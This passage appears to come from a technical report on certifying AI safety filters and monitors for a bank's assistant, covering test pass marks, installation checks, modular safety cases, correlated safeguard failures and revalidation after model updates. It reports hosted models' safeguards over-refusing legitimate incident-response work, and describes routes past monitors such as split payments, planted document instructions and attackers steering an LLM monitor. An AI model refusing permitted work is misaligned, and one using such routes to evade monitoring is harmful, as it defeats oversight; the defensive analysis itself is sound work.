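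Researchers have also compared guard models on prompts that are unlikely to be in the models' training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten publicly available models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks to 33.8% on new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 was only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts. A buyer who chose the model with the highest overall accuracy would have picked one that did very badly on unfamiliar attacks.

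*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined the same problem with 18 datasets. A classifier trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest can score well by learning that dataset's quirks, such as a typical phrase or format, without recognising attacks in general. The study therefore held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. The usual method of splitting each dataset had inflated AUROC, the ranking measure, by 8.4 points. The accuracy gap ranged from 1 to 25 points depending on the dataset.

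Both studies are preprints. They use fixed test sets, so neither measures what an adaptive attacker could do. They do suggest an easy question for vendor A, which is how the filter performs on a dataset that wasn't used to train it, set its threshold or choose its model.

### A pass mark for the bank's filter

Testers of other security products publish simple pass marks. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products for protecting company computers reached its 92% threshold in a test with 50 attack scenarios. The threshold, raised from 90% in earlier years, combines several results. If it counted only blocked attacks, a product could fail four of the 50 scenarios and still pass, and its true failure rate could be as high as 17%. AV-Comparatives doesn't name the three products that fell short, so buyers can't tell them from untested products.

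The bank can instead work backwards from its contract:

| What the tester measures | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on requests for another customer's data | 154 distinct attacks in English and 154 in Polish | At most 9 misses in each language |
| Misses on jailbreaks | 100 distinct attacks in each language | At most 13 misses in each language |
| False positives | 1,000 harmless messages sampled from the bank's traffic | At most 29 blocked |
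| Resistance to an adaptive tester | Two testers, 40 hours each, free to revise messages after a refusal | No single method that gets most of 20 set requests past the filter |

The first three marks follow from the contract's limits of 10%, 20% and 4%, each with 95% confidence. Testing all three takes 1,508 messages, all run at the same threshold. According to vendor A's original data sheet, its filter missed 12 of 100 harmful messages and blocked 30 of 1,000 harmless ones. The filter would have failed the mark for false positives by one message. It would have met the mark for jailbreaks if all 100 harmful messages had been distinct jailbreaks in one language. Vendor A could raise the threshold slightly to block fewer harmless messages, but the filter would then miss more attacks, and the vendor would have to repeat the whole test on new messages.

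No formula gives the adaptive mark, so the bank has to judge who would attack its assistant and how much a success would be worth to them. Eighty hours may be more than enough if the assistant only gives opening times, and far too little if it can make payments. Enough effort will probably defeat any useful filter, so whether or not the testers find a way through, the report should state how long they worked, what they knew about the filter and how many of their messages it blocked.

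## Installing the component and arguing that the whole system is safe

Suppose vendor A's filter passes every test in the plan. The testers sent their messages straight to the filter, so the results apply at the bank only if the bank's software sends the filter the right text and acts on its verdicts. The bank can check that with simple tests. It is much harder to show that the assistant, the filter and the monitor are safe together.

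### Installation checks

Every path to the model has to pass through the filter. The bank's developers can list the paths they know of, such as the website chat, the mobile app, a test page for staff, an overnight job that summarises complaints, and automatic retries after errors. Vendor A then sets the filter to block a harmless marker phrase, and a tester sends the phrase along each path. If the assistant replies, that path bypasses the filter. To find unlisted paths, the bank can give each message an identifier and compare the filter's log with the model provider's record of requests. The bank also has to compare the tool-call monitor's log with the payment system's records, to catch payments that bypass the monitor's gateway.

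The filter also has to check the same text that the model receives. If the host decodes, translates or shortens a message after the check, the filter has approved a different message. The software can compute a digital fingerprint of the customer's message at the filter and again at the model, and raise an alarm if they differ. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that safeguards usually run in sequence, so one that alters the prompt changes what the next one receives. If the bank strips out names and account numbers before the filter runs, the filter may no longer recognise a request for another customer's balance. The contract keeps retrieved documents away from this filter, so anything an attacker plants in a document reaches the model unchecked unless the bank adds a retrieval filter.

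A block must take effect before the tool acts. Some software starts the check and the action at the same time to save time, and cancels the action if the verdict is bad. This works for a draft reply, but a payment may already have gone through. To check for this, a tester can delay the monitor's verdict by ten seconds in a test environment, request a forbidden payment, and look for it in the payment system's records. The chat window is not enough, because it may show a refusal after the money has gone. The tester should also change the amount of a payment after the monitor has approved it, and check that the host sends the changed request back for a new verdict.

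Some monitors can return "review", which means a person should decide. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several safeguards on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. One of them, a language model acting as a judge, answered "review" for 47 of the 560. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure applies at the bank only if the payment waits until someone has looked at it.

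Timeouts are easy to get wrong, because a program that receives an error instead of a verdict may let the message through. The tester should disconnect the filter, overload it and make it return garbled output, and confirm each time that the host withholds the message. Vendor A promises a verdict within half a second for 99.9% of messages, so if the bank handles 10,000 messages a day and withholds those without a timely verdict, it may turn away about ten customers a day. The bank might accept more risk for questions about opening hours than for payments, but it should make that decision itself and not leave it to a default setting.

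Finally, the logs have to reach someone who can act. The bank can trigger a test alert early on a Sunday morning and time how long a person takes to respond. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder who moved through several of the company's computer clusters over a weekend. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day. The bank can't page someone for every block, since about 300 a day are mistakes, but it can page someone when one account triggers 20 blocks in an hour.

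The logs should also record which version of the component produced each verdict. Yang asked a provider for one version of a judge model and got another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only evidence of the switch was a field that Yang had saved with each call. If vendor A's monitor relies on an outside model, the bank could be running a version that nobody tested.

### Harms from the component itself

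A filter that works as designed can still make the assistant worse, most obviously by slowing it down. If a request needs six tool calls and the filter takes up to half a second to check each one, the customer may wait up to three seconds longer. If the delay causes a payment to time out and the assistant sends it again, the customer may be charged twice.

Wrongful blocks add up across components. If the input filter blocks 3% of harmless messages and the output filter blocks 2% of the harmless replies that follow, the bank will turn away nearly 500 customers a day, instead of 300 with the input filter alone. Some of those blocks will be dangerous. A customer who writes "someone is in my account, what can they see?" needs help at once, but the message looks like a request for someone else's data.

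Hugging Face ran into this problem while investigating an intrusion into its systems in July 2026. Its staff wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models hosted by commercial providers. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because, according to Hugging Face, the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own servers. Fortune (2026) reported that many in the industry had noted the refusal, and OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that the intrusion had arisen during an evaluation of its own models.

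The account comes from the company affected, which didn't name the providers, count the refused requests, or say whether a separate filter or the model itself had refused. Later versions add details, such as the claim by Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, that switching models delayed the response. Hugging Face didn't mention a delay in its own post. It reported that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and added that the case is no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

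A filter could block every request from incident investigators and still meet a 1% limit on false positives in ordinary traffic, because investigators send a tiny share of all requests. The bank should therefore test the filter separately on messages from its fraud team and from customers reporting theft, and set a false-positive limit for each group.

Cisco Talos advises security teams to track how often models refuse their requests and to keep a fallback model. One of its designs automatically sends any refused request to a less restricted model. This may suit a closed team of investigators, but on the bank's public assistant it would give every attacker a second, easier target. The bank should therefore restrict any such fallback to logged-in staff.

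The component can also expose data. If vendor A runs the filter as a cloud service, a copy of every customer message now goes to another company, which keeps it for 30 days under the contract. The bank's original approval didn't cover that. Hugging Face saw an advantage in using its own servers because neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. A monitor built on a language model also gives attackers a new target. Yang notes that whoever controls the text of an action can use it to influence the monitor reading it.

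The last harm occurs when people remove existing safeguards because they have a new component. Suppose the bank's staff used to stop 18 of every 20 fraudulent payments by reviewing payments by hand, and the new monitor stops 17. If the bank keeps the reviews, it will probably stop more fraud than before. If it cuts them because it now has a certified monitor, three frauds in 20 will succeed instead of two, even though the monitor performs as certified. The approval for the new component should therefore list the existing safeguards that must stay in place.

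### Safety cases in modules

The bank now needs a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the assistant is acceptably safe with its new components. The bank could write one long document, but it doesn't have vendor A's test records and would have to revise the whole thing whenever a supplier changed something. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (2001), Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, instead divides the safety case into modules that support one another, one for each part of the system.

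A module has a public part, which states the claims that other modules may rely on and the assumptions behind them, and a private part, which contains the detailed argument and evidence. A public claim could be "filter 4.2 misses at most 10% of requests for another customer's data". The bank doesn't need to repeat the private part in its own case, but it needs some reason to trust it, such as a certificate from an outside body.

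The bank starts from what its own case requires. Suppose it has to show that the assistant rarely discloses one customer's data to another. It looks for a public claim that would support this, finds vendor A's, and compares the terms of the two claims. It then writes an agreement that links the modules and records how the bank meets each of vendor A's assumptions. These are the same assumptions as in the component contract, but now each needs evidence from the bank:

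| Vendor A's assumption | The bank's support for it | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| The filter receives the customer's complete message | Matching fingerprints in the installation test | Yes |
| The threshold is 0.5 | The configuration file, with a daily check | Yes |
| Messages are in English or Polish | The host withholds any message that the filter returns as "not covered" | Yes |
| Attacks resemble those in the annex | A comparison with past attacks on the bank | Partly |
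| Joint account holders may see everything in the account | None, because the bank keeps some joint account details private | No |

The bank could not use the claim as it stands because of the problem in the last row. The two companies define "another customer's data" differently, so vendor A's test set has the wrong labels for some of the bank's messages. They could agree on a definition and retest those messages, or the bank could restrict its own claim to accounts with a single holder. In the RobotCorp trial, the unsupported assumption was Google's own oversight, which no customer could supply.

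Agreements can also hide circular reasoning. Vendor A might claim that attackers rarely get past the filter, assuming that the bank suspends an account after three blocked messages. The bank might claim that it suspends attackers quickly, assuming that the filter detects them. Each claim depends on the other, and both would be false if the filter missed every attack. The bank can fix this with evidence that doesn't depend on suspension, such as the filter's miss rate on an attacker's first message.

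### Templates and automatic rules

Two recent proposals aim to make this kind of argument easier to build for AI systems. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and used them to develop templates. Each template combines a type of claim, a type of argument and suitable kinds of evidence. For example, a team that can't measure a system's absolute safety can claim that it is at least as safe as the system it replaces, and support this by comparing the two. The templates are meant to be modular, so a team can keep the structure and replace the claim and evidence for each new system. The paper doesn't give a procedure for checking one module's assumptions against another module's claims.

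Lee and colleagues tried their approach on a government system for evaluating tenders, in which a language model replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the average inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the model and 3.0% without it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the new process, but the evidence for that is thin. If the percentages count tenders, the difference is less than half a tender, and two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The study also used only one of the four proposed patterns, so it didn't test whether several modules combine into a sound case.

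The Composable Assurance Framework, which Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, describes, goes further towards automation. Each piece of evidence becomes a record that software can read. It contains the property tested, a description, the metric, the value, a link to the evidence, and the context in which the value holds. A fingerprint ties the record to one version of a model or dataset. Three rules then produce claims about larger parts of the system:

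- Propagation updates a value when a component changes. In Zhao's example, a chatbot's 8,000 documents are 95% accurate, and someone adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate. The weighted average for the combined set is 92%.
- Aggregation combines values from components that work side by side. If one model has a robustness of 0.8 and another 0.6, Zhao suggests giving a system in which the two vote the lower value, 0.6.
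- Dependency makes one claim conditional on others. The chatbot counts as "truthful" only if its documents are certified and its search finds the right ones often enough.

A program checks the results against a safety policy before each release and can block the release. It can also respond after release. In Zhao's example, the chatbot's rate of factual errors in use rises from 2% to 5%, exceeding the policy's 4% threshold for returning to the previous version.

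Zhao presents the chatbot as a proof of concept, and it shows how a team could keep evidence up to date without rewriting a document. But the results are only as reliable as the assumptions in each rule. The 92% figure is right for a document chosen at random. If most customers ask about the new documents, the accuracy they experience will be closer to 80%.

The rule for combining robustness has a similar weakness. Suppose the two values are the shares of attacks that each model handles correctly. If the system needs both models to be right, it will handle between 40% and 60% of attacks, depending on how much their failures overlap. Zhao's "conservative" figure of 0.6 is therefore the best case. If one correct model is enough, as with two filters that can each block a message, it will handle between 80% and 100%. None of the three rules includes a term for the overlap.

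### When safeguards fail together

Lee and colleagues illustrate one of their arguments with a document-evaluation system that has four layers (policy, testing, controls and monitoring). They argue that the system is acceptably safe because each layer meets its own criteria and the interfaces between layers have been verified. That conclusion also requires the four sets of criteria to be sufficient together. In the example, the system must pass more than 95% of its tests and staff must detect and log incidents within 24 hours, but a system could meet both requirements and still leak data for most of a day.

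Lee and colleagues' "barrier argument", for safeguards that back each other up, requires the safeguards to be independent. The bank might assume they are independent without noticing. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, recommend setting a safety target for the whole system and breaking it down into a maximum failure rate for each component. Suppose the bank wants at most 0.5% of attacks to succeed. It knows that 10% of attacks beat the model, so it asks vendor A for a filter that misses 5%, because 10% × 5% = 0.5%. The multiplication is valid only if the filter works as well on the attacks that beat the model as on the rest.

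Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller worked out the general case in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), which concerned programs written separately to do the same job. Some cases are harder than others. Let a(x) be the probability that one safeguard fails on case x, and b(x) the probability that the other does. Even if the two fail independently on any particular case, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen case is

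P(both fail) = average of a(x) × b(x) = (average of a) × (average of b) + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if cases that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for the other. It is zero if the two difficulties have no linear relation, and the bank can multiply the two averages only in this case. A negative covariance is best, because each safeguard then tends to do well where the other does badly.

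In the bank's case, suppose the filter does miss 5% of attacks overall, but 40% of those that beat the model. Out of 1,000 attacks:

| | Filter catches | Filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that beat the model | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Attacks that the model refuses | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Forty attacks succeed, or 4%, which is eight times the 0.5% that the bank expected. The covariance accounts for the difference of 3.5 percentage points. Both original figures were correct, and vendor A met its contract. This overlap is plausible because the developers of the model and the filter may have trained them on similar collections of known jailbreaks, so an unfamiliar disguise could get past both.

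If the bank knows only the two overall rates, the share of attacks that succeed could be anywhere from zero to 5%. It can safely claim only 5%, the filter's own miss rate. To claim 0.5%, it has to show that the filter misses at most 5% of the attacks that beat the model. By the formula for clean runs, it could show this with 95% confidence if the filter caught all of 59 such attacks. Finding 59 would take about 590 attempts on the unprotected model.

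John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the classic experiment on this question, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without working together. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were good, and six never failed. But more than one version failed in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and as many as eight failed on the same case. Students working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. The experiment covered one small program, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over to other systems. But it shows that separate development alone doesn't justify multiplying failure rates, which matters to a bank that hopes to get independence by buying from two vendors.

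### Measurements on AI safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured overlap in a stack of seven safeguards around two older open models. The stack included a guard model, two activation probes and a filter for unusual text. They separate three easily confused questions. The first is whether attackers can get the same harmful answers past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each. The second is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which the covariance formula describes. The third is how often attackers beat the assembled system. Answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, attackers might beat two filters separately but never find a prompt that gets past both.

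In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the assembled stack let through more attacks than Alotaibi and Ahmed had estimated from measurements of each safeguard alone. It also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% expected from the separate measurements. Such prompts often resemble harmful ones, so ordinary customers would be refused less often, but few companies could use a stack that refuses so much.

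Four of the seven safeguards added little, because on identical prompts they almost always passed on the model's own answer. Under one type of attack, the guard model provided most of the protection and cut the success rate from 74% to 3%. Under another, 19% of attacks got past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the stack, the attacker and the model together. They couldn't show that similar mechanisms caused the overlap, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Even on the unprotected model, two runs of the same attack succeeded on largely the same requests.

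Yang's results are more encouraging for one kind of pairing. They concern agent actions, like the calls that the bank's monitor checks. Yang compared four language-model judges with a layer of 174 fixed text patterns, and counted how many of the 560 dangerous actions each pair missed. These examples count "review" as a catch:

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
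|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge adds roughly a third of what an independent layer would. The rules and the judge together count as about two layers. Adding a judge from another vendor helped little more than adding one from the same vendor. If the bank added vendor B's language-based monitor to vendor A's, it might therefore pay for a second monitor that adds much less protection than an independent layer would.

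A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to its value in the stack. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting "review" as a miss. But the new rules caught none of the actions that had got past any group of three judges. A certificate based on the rule layer alone would have recorded an improvement that the whole system didn't have.

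Yang found no significant correlation between the failures of rules and judges, but the study had too few joint misses to rule one out, and Yang doesn't claim to have proved that they fail independently. The rules' developers had tuned or patched them using two of the three sets of test actions. On the third set, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, so even if the failures are independent, the rules would let through about half of what the judges miss. No attacker adapted to the safeguards during the test.

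Yang's results support pairing vendor A's language-based monitor with a layer like the bank's £500 payment rule. But an attacker who learns the limit can ask for ten payments of £499 to a new payee. The rule will allow all ten, leaving the monitor as the only safeguard unless the bank also limits the daily total.

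## Deciding whether old evidence holds after the host system changes

The test results, installation checks and safety case all describe the assistant as it was when the bank installed vendor A's components. The bank now moves the assistant to a newer model and gives it more tools, including one that sends payments. Vendor A's components stay the same, but some of the evidence about them may no longer apply. Repeating every test would be expensive and sometimes pointless, so the bank has to work out which results it can still use.

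### When a result carries over

The easiest change to handle is a shift in the mix of attacks. Dong and colleagues assess a classifier against an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. If the profile changes, the bank can recalculate a filter's overall miss rate without running the filter again, as it could for a new mix of English and Polish messages. Let qₖ be the share of the new attacks that belong to threat class k, and mₖ the miss rate that the old test measured for that class:

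new miss rate = sum over all classes of qₖ × mₖ

The old evidence holds only if the old test covered every class that occurs in the new use and the filter still misses the same share of each class.

Suppose the bank has a filter that checks both customers' messages and retrieved documents. It detects 98% of direct attacks, which customers type themselves, and 80% of indirect attacks, which someone plants in a document. When 90% of attacks are direct, the filter misses 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% of attacks and detects 96.2%. Once the assistant can send payments, planting instructions becomes more profitable, and the mix might shift to 40% direct and 60% indirect. The unchanged filter would then miss 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8% and detect 87.2%, so the share of attacks that get through would more than triple.

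A class that used to be rare may also have few test cases. If the 20% miss rate comes from four misses in 20 indirect attacks, the true rate could be as high as 40%, and the overall miss rate at the new mix could be nearly 25%. The bank should therefore test more indirect attacks before it relies on the 12.8%. The new mix is also a guess, so the bank is again safer planning for the miss rate of the worst tested class, here 20%.

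The same calculation works for false positives. Suppose the input filter wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary questions and 10% of payment instructions, such as "send £200 to Anna". If payment instructions make up 5% of harmless messages, the false-positive rate is 1.45%. If they make up half, the rate is 5.5%, above the contract's limit of 4%.

### What reweighting can't repair

If a tenth of the new attacks are of a kind vendor A never tested, such as instructions hidden in the payment tool's own responses, the formula has no miss rate to use for them. With the other nine-tenths split 40/60 as before, the tested classes contribute 0.9 × 12.8%, or about 11.5 percentage points, to the overall miss rate. The untested class adds between zero and 10 points. The bank can say only that the filter misses between 11.5% and 21.5% of attacks.

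The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, is the classic case of a part used in untested conditions. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. Its software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and a value related to that velocity became too large for the software to store as a 16-bit number, so the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

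The Ariane 4 engineers had considered this kind of error and protected four of the seven variables they found at risk. They left the other three unprotected because they judged that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was sound for Ariane 4. But the specification for the reused unit left out Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody tested the unit against it. Engineers ran full-flight simulations with simulated units instead of real ones, partly because they considered the real ones already qualified. Reweighting Ariane 4's flight record would not have revealed the problem, because the record contained no flights at those speeds.

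The formula also fails when a class is familiar but its cases look different. If the old model gave forbidden share tips in one blunt sentence, and the new one puts them in a table after three paragraphs of caveats, the output filter's old miss rate was measured on text it no longer receives. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition that included classifying traces of models' output as safe or unsafe, shows how much performance can drop when the data changes. One trained classifier scored 0.834 on validation data, which resembled its training data, and 0.448 on the competition's test set. These scores don't separate the effect of a new model from other differences in the data. The entry did better with two simpler checks, whether the original request was harmful and whether the trace contained a refusal.

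### What each component reads

Which old error rates are at risk depends largely on whether a component reads the customers' text, the model's text or the model's activations:

| Change in the host | Input filter | Output filter | Reasoning monitor | Activation monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Low | High | High | High |
| Fine-tuning | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| New instructions | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
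| New tools | High | High | High | Medium |
| New documents to retrieve | Low, or high if the filter reads them | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| New language | High | High | High | High |
| Longer context | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Second filter in front | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are inferences, and experiments support some of them better than others.

The same input filter normally gives the same text the same verdict whichever model answers, so rerunning the old attacks through it after a model update would only reproduce the old results. But the bank loses its evidence about how the filter and the model work together. In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 attacks got past both. The new model will have different weaknesses, so the bank has to find attacks that get past it and count how many of those the filter catches.

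Fine-tuning the model on the bank's own call transcripts would change the style of the replies that the output filter checks. Duan notes that fine-tuning can also weaken the model's safety training. More harmful replies would then reach the filter.

A guardrail may also depend on a language model. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a session where 35 participants tried a guardrail that could search the web before giving a verdict. It searched on every run and averaged 4.1 tool calls with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, but averaged only 0.2 with GPT-5 Nano. If the bank runs such a guardrail on the same model as the assistant, updating that model also changes the guardrail.

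A reasoning monitor faces a further problem when the bank first moves to a model that writes out its reasoning. Across 18 guard models, *TRACE* found reasoning substantially harder to judge than prompts or final replies, so a good result on replies doesn't carry over to reasoning. Moving between reasoning models can also cause trouble. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than before. This doesn't give a miss rate for any particular monitor, but adjusting a threshold won't recover relevant thoughts that a model leaves out of its written reasoning.

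### Activation monitors moved to changed models

Duan ran the largest of the experiments on activation monitors, using two small open models and four kinds of probe. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, private data, and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan trained each probe on the original model, froze it, and applied it to the model after each of 12 updates. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training sample. A "big drop" meant that AUROC, the ranking measure, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.05.

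| Update | Combinations with a big drop | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1% to 3% | None |
| Fine-tuning | 43% to 54% | 14% |

The probes for private data, which the bank would need most, were the most fragile, with a big drop in 57% of combinations compared with 8% for the refusal probes. Some of the fine-tuning had directly retrained how the model handled private data, which may explain part of the difference. AUROC also understated the damage. For the probes that detected harmful prompts, the median AUROC loss was only 0.024, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the median share of harmful prompts caught fell by ten percentage points.

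Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, got a much more reassuring result. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set and between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

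The probes read different positions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Duan's read the last position of the formatted prompt, just before the reply begins, while Tsatsos's averaged the last eight positions of the plain prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared such positions in an authorship task. Probes transferred between original and further-trained models with little loss where the model was processing the text, but only partly where it was forming its answer. That task was unrelated to safety, so this explanation is tentative. Tsatsos also chose the layer that worked best on the training data, while Duan's totals include all six layers tested.

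Even Tsatsos's result doesn't justify keeping the bank's old threshold, because Shire and Kim found that false positives can rise sharply while AUROC barely changes. Tsatsos's probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reach the most alarming conclusion, but on weaker evidence. They added artificial noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, and applied a frozen toxicity classifier to them. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. They describe the noise as rotating an embedding by about 1°, but their formula for random noise adds it separately to each of at least 896 dimensions, which rotates the embedding by roughly 30°. The real updates that Tsatsos studied caused rotations of similar size and did little harm, probably because a real update,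 unlike random noise, moves similar texts in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. Their warning about confidence is still useful. The classifier was highly confident in 72% of its errors, so the bank needs labelled test cases and can't rely on falling confidence to reveal a broken monitor.

A probe broken by an update may be easy to repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, worked out how the activations had moved, and mapped the new ones back before applying the old probe. This repaired all 111 combinations that needed it. Recovering half the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a low standard, but the private-data probes returned almost exactly to their original level. The method requires access to both models' activations, and the repaired monitor needs its own test.

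### Instructions, tools and documents

New instructions to the assistant don't affect an input filter that never sees them. But changing the text around a message can substantially change some filters' verdicts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested the same prompts in seven templates, which supply the standard wording that tells a guard model what to judge. Across the templates, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by 1.0 percentage point and ShieldGemma-2B's by 20.7. If the bank's developers rewrite the code that prepares text for vendor A's filter, they should compare the filter's verdicts before and after the change, even if the customer's words stay the same.

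An instruction such as "answer in a table" changes the form of every reply an output filter checks. An instruction to use tools more readily can affect reasoning monitors. *Mind the GAP* (2026) examined 4,972 traces in which language models made unsafe tool calls. When the instructions encouraged tool use, the share of failures classed as passive compliance rose to 57%. This is consistent with the models deliberating less before the call, which would leave a reasoning monitor with less text to check.

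Adding tools to the host system can invalidate more of the old evidence than any other change, because it alters what counts as harmful. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) points out that guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma treat safety as a property of text in isolation. "Pay £400 to J. Smith" is harmless as text, but if the host can make payments, it could be fraud, depending on who asked and who J. Smith is.

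An output filter that checks replies can also miss what the assistant does. *Mind the GAP* describes a failure in which the model removed private data from its reply but sent the same data to a tool. The filter would have correctly passed the reply while the data leaked. Reasoning monitors have a similar weakness. In 629 of 636 unsafe traces about legal work, the model reasoned about the risk and then made the tool call anyway, so a monitor that treats cautious reasoning as a good sign would pass most of them.

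Retrieval matters most when a filter first starts to receive documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* varied the number of documents that accompanied each text and found that a single document significantly altered guard models' verdicts, while further documents added few changes. If a filter already receives five documents with each message, an increase to ten probably needs only a brief check. Vendor A's input filter is unaffected because it never receives documents.

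### Language, length and a second filter

Suppose the bank wants to serve customers in Spanish, for which vendor A's filter currently returns "not covered". The filter's English results are a poor guide to how it would perform in Spanish. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared two guard models built on the same underlying model. The one trained in English averaged 64.22 out of 100 across languages at identifying harmful text, and the one with multilingual training averaged 81.69. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested guard models in African languages and found that every family of models did best in English, with a top score of 98.56. A vendor that reports only English results may therefore be showing the filter's best case.

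Some filters do generalise across languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard model that performed about as well in languages with little training text, including some absent from its own training, as in the languages it had learned from. But the bank can't tell from English results alone whether its filter generalises this way. Translating the policy adds another uncertainty, since Pakzad reports that guardrails gave different scores for identical policies in English and Farsi.

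The host model's own resistance also varies with language, in ways that are hard to predict. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses. Unexpectedly, 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text. The bank therefore can't assume that its filters will have either more or less to catch in Spanish than in English.

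Longer conversations cause problems for any component that reads text. A filter may cut off the end of a long message, and vendor A tested its filter only up to 1,000 words. Kramár and colleagues found that existing activation monitor designs have difficulty with the move from short to long inputs. The bank should place attacks at the beginning, middle and end of long inputs, because a test that always puts the attack at the end could miss the problem.

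Adding a second filter in front of vendor A's can raise vendor A's miss rate while making the assistant safer. Suppose vendor A's filter alone misses 50 of 1,000 attacks. A new filter in front of it stops 900 and lets through the 100 hardest. Vendor A's filter misses 30 of those. Its miss rate on the attacks it receives has risen from 5% to 30%, but the total number of attacks that get through has fallen from 50 to 30. The bank should judge the pair by that total.

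### Keeping, bridging or redoing each result

The bank can now list every assumption in the component contract and the safety case that the change affects, then choose one of three options for each result that depends on one of these assumptions. It keeps the result, reweighting if necessary, when the component still reads the same kind of text and the old test covered every class. It runs a bridging test, a small test of whether an old result still holds, when the class is familiar but the miss rate may have changed. It repeats the full test when the class is new or the old result concerned something that no longer exists, such as the previous model's weaknesses.

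For the move to a newer model with a payment tool, the list might look like this:

| Old result | What changed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter's misses on requests for another customer's data | Nothing that the filter reads | Keep, with new class shares |
| Input filter's false positives | Customers now type payment instructions | Bridge, with messages from a pilot |
| Output filter's misses | A different model writes the replies | Bridge, class by class |
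| Filter's record on attacks that beat the model | The new model has different weaknesses | Redo |
| Tool-call monitor's misses | Payments are an untested class | Redo |
| Installation checks | Payments take a new route | Redo for that route |

Any legal duty to reassess the system is a separate matter. If the bank has many monitors to check, it can start with those most likely to have failed. Duan trained a program to predict which these would be from information available before the update. When 30% of the combinations could be rechecked, the program found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than a simpler method based on past averages. Duan recommends using it to set priorities, not to replace testing.

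### The size of a bridging test

Suppose the output filter used to catch 95% of a class of attack, and the bank wants to know if that has fallen to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance, called the test's power, of noticing a real fall of that size. The usual approximation for the number of attacks is

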